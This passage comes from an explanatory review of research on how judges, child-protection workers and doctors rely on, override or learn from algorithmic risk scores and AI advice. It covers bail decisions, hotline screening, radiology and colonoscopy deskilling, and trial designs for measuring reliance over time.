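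The recommendation itself therefore accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40%. The estimates from before the law are noisy because they rest on less than three months of data, but a simpler check is consistent with them. About 7% of cases were misdemeanours by people with no risk factors. Judges should be able to see that these people are low risk without a label, yet the rate of lenient bail in these cases rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

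Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone harmless. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending or missing court, and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10 units. The expected loss from lenient bail is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Money bail would keep this defendant in jail half the time, and the judge counts jailing them as a loss of 3 units, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the judge demands money. If the legislature then recommends lenient bail, the judge can point to the law when something goes wrong. If that reduces the loss from blame to 7 units, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 1.4, and the judge chooses it while still believing the risk is 20%.

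Kentucky judges had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, though a couple of words would do. Some may have followed it to save the trouble, or out of respect for the legislature, rather than from fear of blame. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Two other findings make blame a more plausible explanation. Virginia had a separate risk tool for sex offenders, designed to allow longer sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that sentences for rape fell after its introduction. The tool raised only the upper end of the recommended range for rape, so judges could still be lenient, and the researchers had earlier suggested that a low score protected lenient judges politically.

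*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards they went back to normal, and rates of pretrial misconduct (reoffending or missing court) hardly changed. Judges' beliefs about risk are unlikely to change with the electoral calendar, so reliance on a model can apparently rise and fall for reasons unrelated to learning.

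Incentives could also produce racial disparities if a recommendation protects some judges more than others. In a March 2024 version of the Kentucky paper, Albright reported that lenient recommendations had widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score. As in the two-county example, this was mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. By November 2024, the abstract no longer mentioned race, and the main text of the April 2025 version uses race only as a control variable. Removing the result doesn't show that it was wrong, but it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

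### Whether overrides are mistakes

A judge with aims of their own may override a model for good reasons or override it badly. To tell which, researchers need to know what would have happened if the judge had decided differently. This is hard to know in bail cases because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, which also makes it hard for judges to learn from experience.

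*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) avoids this problem in a study of a large mid-Atlantic city. It compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges don't look worse just because they release more people. For example, a judge might release 70% of defendants, of whom 16% reoffend or miss court. The algorithm would have released the 70% with the lowest scores. Judges detained some of these people, so there is no record of whether they would have reoffended or missed court if released.

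The city's courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so all judges see similar defendants, and comparing judges makes it possible to estimate the missing misconduct rate. Suppose that judges who release 80% of the low-scoring group see a misconduct rate of 12% among those released, and judges who release 90% see a rate of 13%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The judge in the example had a rate of 16%, so the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points.

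The real figure was 2.4 points on average, a 15% increase in misconduct. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90% and 10% figures. These estimates depend on how the researchers extend the line, but they got similar results with other methods, including one that stops at the most lenient judge and puts bounds on the rest.

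The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to weak signals, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, detaining more low-risk people with no detectable reduction in misconduct. In a survey, the worse judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

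This is the best evidence that selective use leads to errors as well as disparities. But it measures errors against a single aim, preventing misconduct at a given release rate. In bail cases, the law limits judges to roughly that aim. Angelova and colleagues also found much the same pattern within groups of defendants defined by race, age or seriousness of the charge. At sentencing, however, a judge may legitimately consider culpability, so the same method would count some defensible leniency as a mistake.

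### The same score for different defendants

Court records leave out much of what a judge sees and hears, so a racial gap at the same score could reflect real differences between cases. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same information. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online participants to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend or miss court if released. Each read short profiles of 25 real defendants from a pool of 500. A randomly chosen group also saw a model's risk score.

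Green and Chen measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

This measure resembles the weight on advice, but it compares two groups of people instead of one person's first and final answers. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

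The effect on the estimates themselves is small. Where the score was higher, seeing it raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. This difference is statistically significant when Green and Chen analyse every prediction separately, but not when they average the predictions for each defendant. The score also improved participants' accuracy by a similar proportion for both races.

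Race itself helped to explain why higher scores had more influence, but not why participants departed from the score. They went above the score for defendants with more arrests, convictions or missed court dates, and Black defendants had more of these on average. The model had already taken these into account, so participants were counting them twice. Participants did not have to answer to voters and earned a bonus for accuracy, so people can evidently produce a disparity without pursuing any aim that conflicts with the model's.

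A second study by Green and Chen, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the score, for loans as well as bail, and found racial bias in how participants used it every time. All these participants were laypeople. Related evidence from judges concerns wealth rather than race. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice decision making* summarises a study by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan in which risk information led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones.

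### Judges who ignore the tool

Some professionals hardly use the machine at all. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about a risk tool that courts there adopted in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and one called it "a non-thing". Pruss had approached 86 judges, and the 15 who agreed to talk probably knew more about such tools than most of their colleagues.

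Their reasons had little to do with distrust of algorithms, since even firm supporters of risk assessment disliked this tool. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed most of what the tool displayed. Judges now saw only "Additional Information", a suggestion to order a background report, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, and "NA" for everyone else. Counties already had norms about when to order these reports, and information about the tool was poorly communicated to judges.

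Pruss's interviews complicate the idea that people ignore a model because it conflicts with their aims, and so does *Risk and Resources*, which draws on 24 interviews about low-level sentencing in Virginia. It finds that how judges use the score depends partly on which alternative programmes are available locally. A judge cannot send someone to a drug programme that doesn't exist. If such programmes are scarcer in poorer areas, overrides will fall more heavily on poor defendants there, regardless of what the judge wants.

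Other interviews fit the view better. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who uses a score this way may have made the same decision without it. People with less independence have less room to use scores selectively. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode their tool's recommendations to detain someone, perhaps because they had less freedom than judges.

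### Decisions and beliefs

The court studies record what judges decided, but not how risky they thought each defendant was before hearing the score, so it is hard to tell whether a judge's view of risk changed. A Kentucky judge who started granting lenient bail may have felt safer from blame, or may have come to believe that moderate-risk defendants were less dangerous than they had seemed. The labels only ranked defendants, so judges could have inferred from a recommendation to release the moderate group that its risk was low in absolute terms.

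In Albright's data, judges' use of lenient bail barely changed for high-risk defendants, about whom the law made no recommendation. If judges had become more relaxed about risk in general, they should have become more lenient with this group too. The result therefore suggests that judges changed their behaviour only where a recommendation applied, although a modest change in beliefs might not have been enough to alter decisions about the riskiest people.

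Selective use and inherited bias can also occur in the same person. A judge might override high scores for teenagers on principle while gradually coming to assess everyone else the way the model does, and the court's records would show only the overrides. The court could detect the gradual change only with laboratory tests for inherited bias, such as asking judges for their own estimates before they see the model's.

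## The view that people correct the machine and learn from it

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but 10% did better. The third view of the feedback loop is that people who can improve on the model are common wherever decision-makers know things that it doesn't. A hotline worker hears the caller and a doctor sees the patient, while a model has only the data recorded in a usable form. A person who is less accurate than the model overall can still be useful by recognising some of the cases in which it is wrong.

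This view also holds that people can learn from the machine. If repeated exposure to a model can make people more biased, it should also be able to make them more accurate. Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm did reduce participants' errors, even in estimates they made before seeing its answer. A good model could therefore leave people better at working alone. But someone can catch a model's mistakes for years without learning anything from it, so the claim that people correct the machine and the claim that they learn from it need separate evidence.

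### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reported families. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 that reflects how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the case is flagged, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

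The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a long record could get the score of a family with a much shorter one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. The fault created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have run themselves, since it involved showing staff wrong scores about real children. If staff simply followed the score, they would investigate cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

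When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and about 30% of the others. They also seem to have picked the right cases, since more than half of the investigations in the underestimated group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the rest.

In a longer paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova analysed 10,946 reports from after the tool was introduced. Just over half of the displayed scores were too low and about a quarter were too high, though only 10% of cases were off by more than 5 points. The fault also removed the flag from more than two-thirds of the cases that should have had one. Staff investigated these cases about as often as the ones that kept their flag.

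The errors were not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Zeros distort the score most for families with a lot on record, so the underestimated cases may have been riskier in ways that the correct score didn't capture either. This fits the finding that, among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. A falsely low score is unlikely to have made staff more worried, so something else in these cases, such as the allegation itself, probably did. The fault is therefore good evidence that staff did not follow the score blindly, but it can't show how much a wrong score swayed them.

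The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff clearly resisted these only at the top of the range. In the longer analysis, just 41 cases were flagged by mistake. Staff seem to have investigated them more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. With so few cases this could be chance, but it looks like automation bias. It also appears in the cases where staff had to go to a supervisor to override the flag.

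Staff could catch a wrong score because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct records themselves. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after its introduction will do as well. This matters for the feedback loop because, after enough turnover, nobody at the hotline will have worked without a score.

### Racial and income gaps at the hotline

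Fogliato and colleagues also compared how often different groups of families faced an investigation. They calculated what would have happened if cases had been selected by the tool's score alone, highest first, with the same total number of investigations.

| Who decided | Cases with a Black child / other cases | Poorer neighbourhoods / others |
|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% / 59% | 66% / 61% |
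| Staff with the tool | 62% / 53% | 58% / 57% |
| The tool alone | 66% / 51% | 65% / 54% |

(A poorer neighbourhood here is one where at least 20% of households are below the poverty level.)

The tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 15 percentage points, while the decisions of staff who used it had a gap of 9. The gap was also 9 points before the tool arrived, so staff prevented an increase but did not shrink the existing gap. The income gap seems to have narrowed from 5 points to 1, but in a regression that accounts for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, the tool had no detectable effect on either gap.

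Staff also did not follow the score more closely for one group than for another, unlike decision-makers in some studies of courts. A higher score raised the chance of an investigation by a similar amount for Black children and for other children. Staff and the tool differed because of the weight staff gave to facts other than the score.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, studied the same hotline and counted individual children. They found a gap between Black and white children of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for staff with the tool. Following the tool alone would also have meant investigating more children than staff did, which may account for part of the difference. The comparison by Fogliato and colleagues avoids this problem by holding the number of investigations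 constant.

Staff could reduce the disparity without making fewer errors, and the evidence on their accuracy is inconclusive. In their original analysis, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff using the tool. The county then sent them a better dataset, which reversed the result: 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. They no longer claim that either is more accurate. They also point out that these figures measure how well staff predict the outcomes the tool was designed to predict, which is not what staff are trying to do.

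### Better decisions without following the score

A trial in Colorado avoids this problem by using hospital records, which the child-protection agency does not control. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) worked with a large county where teams of about five people discuss each report and decide together. For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomly selected the households whose risk scores teams could see. It covered 4,681 children. The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the current allegation.

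Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Neither result is conclusive, because if the score had no effect, differences this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time for injuries and 5% for the index.

Surprisingly, the teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or shifting their investigations towards children with high scores. With or without the tool, high-scoring and low-scoring children were about equally likely to face an investigation. Notes from the discussions suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, teams talked more about what the score left out, such as who lived in the home and what had changed. This is the best evidence for the view that people correct the machine, because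 the teams did better by treating the score as background to information that the model lacked. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

The trial offers much less support for the claim about learning. If the teams had learned from the score to make better decisions, they would also have decided better about families without a score, and the difference between the two groups would have shrunk. Instead, the benefit was about the same for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the trial. (It disappeared for the last quarter, perhaps because little time was left to observe hospital visits.) In interviews, workers described no conscious change in how they handled families without a score. The estimates for each quarter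 are too imprecise to rule out some learning, but people can evidently benefit from a model each time they use it without getting noticeably better at working alone.

### A nurse who came to anticipate a model

A more striking report of learning comes from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, sees up to 100 children a month with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve by themselves and others need surgery. Clinicians can check for an obstruction with a nuclear scan, which exposes the child to radiation and can require a needle and a catheter.

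Colleagues at the hospital built a model that estimates from ultrasound images whether a child has an obstruction that will need surgery. They tested it in a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions for real patients as they arrive but the predictions are not used in their care. According to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, Rickard began to anticipate the model's output during this trial. Over three years, the share of children she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58%. Kwong and colleagues published this case study, which Vicente and Matute cite, in *NEJM AI*.

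The research team calls the change "induced belief revision". It is data-induced when clinicians develop an unconscious intuition while collecting and labelling data for a model, and model-induced when they have seen enough of a model's inputs and outputs to anticipate its prediction for a new patient. Both forms can change clinicians' decisions even when they are not using the AI.

A silent trial should prevent this. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a set-up in which a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and the clinical team could not see them. But Rickard oversees the model as well as treating the patients, and she co-authored that paper, which would explain how she came to know the model's tendencies.

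One person's record isn't enough to show that the model caused the change. Rickard also gained three years of experience, and nobody did the same job without the model for comparison. SickKids attributes the fall directly to her exposure to the model and reports no other changes to her practice, but the mix of patients could have shifted. Fewer scans are an improvement only if clinicians don't miss more obstructions as a result, and the hospital's account includes no figures on this.

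In the first group of silent-trial patients, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, largely because the images were in a different file format from its training images. After the team corrected this and retrained it, the model detected 97% of obstructed kidneys in a new group and correctly cleared 54% of the others. A clinician who had learned from the faulty version would presumably have ordered more scans. Rickard's team treats induced belief revision as a bias to guard against, even though it appears to have helped here. They suggest limiting clinicians' exposure to the model, especially where one person provides most of the care.

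### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

People who have information that the model lacks still have to combine it with the model's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The combined opinion of five experienced specialists served as the right answer.

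The clinical history made radiologists more accurate, so they have useful information that the AI doesn't use. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Giving good advice too little weight can't by itself make anyone less accurate, but counting the same evidence twice can. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a radiologist and the AI both look at a patient's X-ray and put the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

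- If the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is a chance of 94%.
- If the AI has only picked up the same shadow that the radiologist saw, it adds nothing, and the chance is still 80%.
- A radiologist who assumes that the evidence is separate, but gives the AI half the weight it deserves, arrives at 4 × √4 = 8 to 1, or 89%.

The last answer is too low if the evidence is separate and too high if it is the same. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes.

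Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, found double counting again in a survey experiment with 372 Danish primary care doctors. The doctors estimated the chance that fictional patients had a urinary tract infection, saw a test result, and estimated again. The result came from an ordinary urine dipstick for some doctors and from a hypothetical AI tool with the same accuracy for others. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them effectively ignored it. Some doctors saw both results and learned that the AI's result already incorporated the dipstick result, but they still treated the dipstick as new evidence.

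The doctors also misinterpreted the AI's results. The AI and the dipstick both detected 80% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in 60% of patients without one. Starting from a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise the estimate to 67% and a negative one should lower it to 25%, so a negative result should change the estimate more. Doctors allowed for this with the dipstick, but they reacted about equally to positive and negative results from the AI. As a result, they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

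The doctors' skill with the dipstick gives mild support to the learning claim. They know that test from training and practice, so they might come to use an AI tool equally well. But the experiment did not follow anyone as they gained experience, and the doctors still counted the dipstick twice when they saw it alongside the AI.

### Errors that one case can reveal

People learn about a tool's errors from experience only if they can recognise the errors when they occur. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians could see who recovered, and the recoveries showed that the classification was wrong. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both types of patient, and in the other it didn't work at all. In both experiments, physicians gave it more often to the supposedly sensitive patients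 and judged it more effective for them. Most did not use the recoveries to correct the AI's classification.

The physicians could not have found this error from any single patient. They would have had to compare recovery rates across many patients, with and without treatment, for each type. A hotline worker in Allegheny County could find that a score was wrong by opening one family's file. People are therefore most likely to correct a model when its errors are visible within a case and they have independent information to check it against. Grimon and Mills credit their result to workers who had their own information and understood what went into the score. They consider this consistent with a 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI teams by Vaccaro and colleagues.

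For people to learn good habits, the model also has to be accurate, which can conflict with the need for people to have information it lacks. The Colorado model left out the current allegation because the text of new reports never reached the servers where it ran. In radiology, privacy law and logistics make it hard to train AI on clinical histories. If organisations overcome these obstacles, their models will probably become more accurate, but people will have less to add. Human judgements and the model's will then rest on more of the same evidence, as they did when the radiologists and the Danish doctors went wrong.

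## Whether reliance grows, fades or corrects itself with experience

The three views predict different effects from using a model for a long time. If people learn the machine's bias, their own judgements should drift towards the model's output and stay there after they stop using the model. If bias comes from people using the advice selectively, reliance should rise and fall with their aims and incentives, as it did among the elected bail judges before a vote. If people correct the machine and learn from it, they should get better at telling good advice from bad.

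Most studies can't show whether reliance grows, fades or corrects itself because they don't measure change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance from 2023 to mid-2026. All of them gave some people assistance more than once, but only 51 examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lingered after it ended. That count is approximate, because an AI tool did the searching and first reading, and the one human reviewer corrected its answer to that question 36 times. Most of the trials were also short, with a median of 28 decisions per person, so they provide little evidence about months of use.

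### Four effects of assistance

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares people with different histories at the same moment. Suppose a hospital has had a diagnostic model for a year. On a given day, doctors who have never used it get 70% of cases right, and doctors using it for the first time get 80%. Doctors who have used it all year get 76%, and those who lose it that day after a year of use get 66%.

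| Effect | Symbol | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | δ | Assisted for the first time, minus never assisted | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| Habituation | Δ | Always assisted, minus assisted for the first time | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Global | τ | Always assisted, minus never assisted | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Skilling | λ | Assistance withdrawn, minus never assisted | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ). A hospital that tested the model only on newcomers would expect a gain of ten points and end up with six. After a year, switching the model off takes the doctors from 76% to 66%, so they might still think it adds ten points, but four of those points are skill they would have kept if they had never used it.

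The comparisons have to be made on the same day because other things also change over a year, such as the doctors' experience and the mix of patients. Suppose the immediate effect was 12 points when the model arrived and is 10 points now, perhaps because the doctors have improved by themselves and need less help. Habituation has removed another four points, so the global effect has fallen from 12 points to 6. A hospital that tracked only its total benefit could not separate the two causes.

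If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people are learning to use the tool, which they could do on practice cases instead. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as in the example, the benefit is wearing off.

However, it could be wearing off for opposite reasons. Suppose, using the accuracy formula from the first section, that a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and a model is right 80% of the time. The doctor reaches 80% by accepting 59% of the model's good corrections and 30% of its bad ones. Accuracy falls to 76% if reliance grows and the doctor accepts 58% of the bad corrections, or if reliance fades and the doctor accepts only about 43% of the good ones. A decline in the doctor's own first answers would also lower accuracy. To tell whether reliance has grown or faded, researchers have to record responses to right and wrong advice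 separately.

### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose estimating all four effects by randomly assigning people to different schedules of assistance. Some people have assistance throughout the trial and some never have it. Others begin without it and gain it in the second month, the third month, or a later one. The rest begin with it and lose it at one of those same points.

Each month then contains all the necessary comparisons. In month four, for example, researchers can compare people who have had no assistance so far with those who start receiving it that month, to measure the effect of first-time assistance, and with those who lose it that month, to measure the effect of withdrawal. Comparing the new starters with people who have had assistance since the beginning gives the habituation effect.

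A simpler trial that gives some people the model throughout and others nothing can measure the global effect but can't separate its parts. In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers used a more problematic design, randomising case by case so that the same person had help with some cases and not others. This is efficient if people treat every case afresh, but if they adapt, the help they had on earlier cases also affects how they handle the unassisted ones.

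In the hospital example, suppose that each doctor has help with half of the cases, and that half the exposure produces half the adaptation. Accuracy on assisted cases will be 78%, halfway between 80% and 76%. Accuracy on unassisted cases will be 68%, halfway between 70% and 66%. The measured benefit in the trial will be ten points, although adopting the model for every case would bring only six. Accuracy on the unassisted cases is lower than it would be without the model, because the doctors handling them have already lost some of their skill.

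A trial can also underestimate the benefit of a model's advice. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's mathematical examples, people agree with the model more often the more they use it. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and full exposure, meaning assistance on every case, raises agreement by 20 percentage points whether or not the model is right. Each additional agreement replaces the opposite answer with the model's, so accuracy rises by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. In a long trial that assists half the cases, people get only half the exposure, so the trial underestimates the gain by 6 points.

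The Colorado child-protection trial may have this problem, because the same teams discussed families with and without a risk score. Anything they learned from the scores would have made the tool look less useful than it was.

Staggered schedules can require many people, though. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trials in which agreement grows with use. Their design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only when a trial had more than about 175 people if adaptation was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. The design also assumes that the model stays the same and that colleagues don't influence one another, which is hard to arrange within one hospital department. It suits language models poorly because their answers depend on what each user asks and may adapt to that user over time.

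### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence on withdrawing machine advice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

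Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the system was on some days and off on others, following a random schedule. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without it in the three months afterwards.

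With the AI on, the rate in those later months was 25.3%, three points lower than before anyone had used it, though that difference could be due to chance. A trial that began after the AI's arrival would still have shown a gain of about three points from using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in the unassisted group were also using it on other patients. This is the same distortion as in the hospital example.

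If the doctors would have stayed at 28.4% without the AI, the skilling effect was −6 points. But no centre went without the AI for comparison, so the study can't show whether they would have. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and listed trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

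Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. When they adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI's introduction. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

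The decline was also uneven. The centre with the highest initial rate fell 12 points from 39.7%, while the two centres that started at about 22% fell much less. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the fourteen male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the best centres, since an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a lower one. This would explain why some groups fell more than others, but it explains the overall decline less well, because the researchers didn't choose these centres for having unusually high recent rates.

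Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). The drop in detection may therefore have been mostly among less dangerous growths, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

### Lost skill or a temporary lapse

These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think people who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. If the doctors were only searching less thoroughly, they might recover once they knew the AI wasn't coming back.

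In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that tested 13 doctors under those conditions over 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doctors can judge without waiting for laboratory results. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

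| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed at any stage. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. As a group, they also had a higher rate after using it than before, but this was mostly due to which doctors did the examinations. The three with the lowest rates at the start performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The trial therefore found neither deskilling nor upskilling.

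Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. That would explain why the two results differ, but so would a smaller effect than the Polish study reported. The Norwegian data on experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. The Norwegian trial also took the doctors many months and had no group that never used AI, so improvement with practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

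Some evidence elsewhere points to upskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after a similar AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But people can improve over three years for many reasons besides the AI. The evidence outside medicine is also unsettled. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on deskilling in general as nascent, though they cite a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues whose title states that AI assistance "reduces persistence and hurts independent performance".

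### Repeated advice, with and without the right answers

Experience might not only improve people's skill at the task. They could also learn how good the model is and adjust their reliance on it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) gave 377 participants many opportunities to do so. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is here the process that produces the advice.) Each participant saw 160 faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. After each estimate, they received an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate.

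The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of the faces, and their final estimates for 66%. Neither figure showed a statistically significant trend over the 160 rounds, and participants moved about as far towards the advice at the end as at the beginning. For 91% of participants, always following the AI would have been more accurate than their own final estimates, so most people had a good reason to rely on it more, but they didn't learn to.

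This is probably because they had little to learn from. After each final estimate they moved on to the next face without finding out the person's age, so they could see how often the AI agreed with them, but not which estimate was right when it didn't. Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants how accurate the AI was, but this had little effect on how they used its advice. When asked afterwards, the informed participants estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, and the others at 67%.

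This result may be consistent with Glickman and Sharot's finding that participants picked up a network's bias without learning the right answers. Their network called 65% of the faces sad when half were, whereas the AI in this experiment said "over 21" for about 56% of the faces when half were, so there was less bias to pick up. A test for trends in accuracy could also miss a small drift towards answering "over 21", since that would make people more accurate on some faces and less accurate on others. And the average could have stayed flat because some participants came to rely on the AI more and others less.

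An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, described a new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. This is probably the experiment that Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) report in *Advised by an Algorithm*, and the full results are less discouraging than the article suggests.

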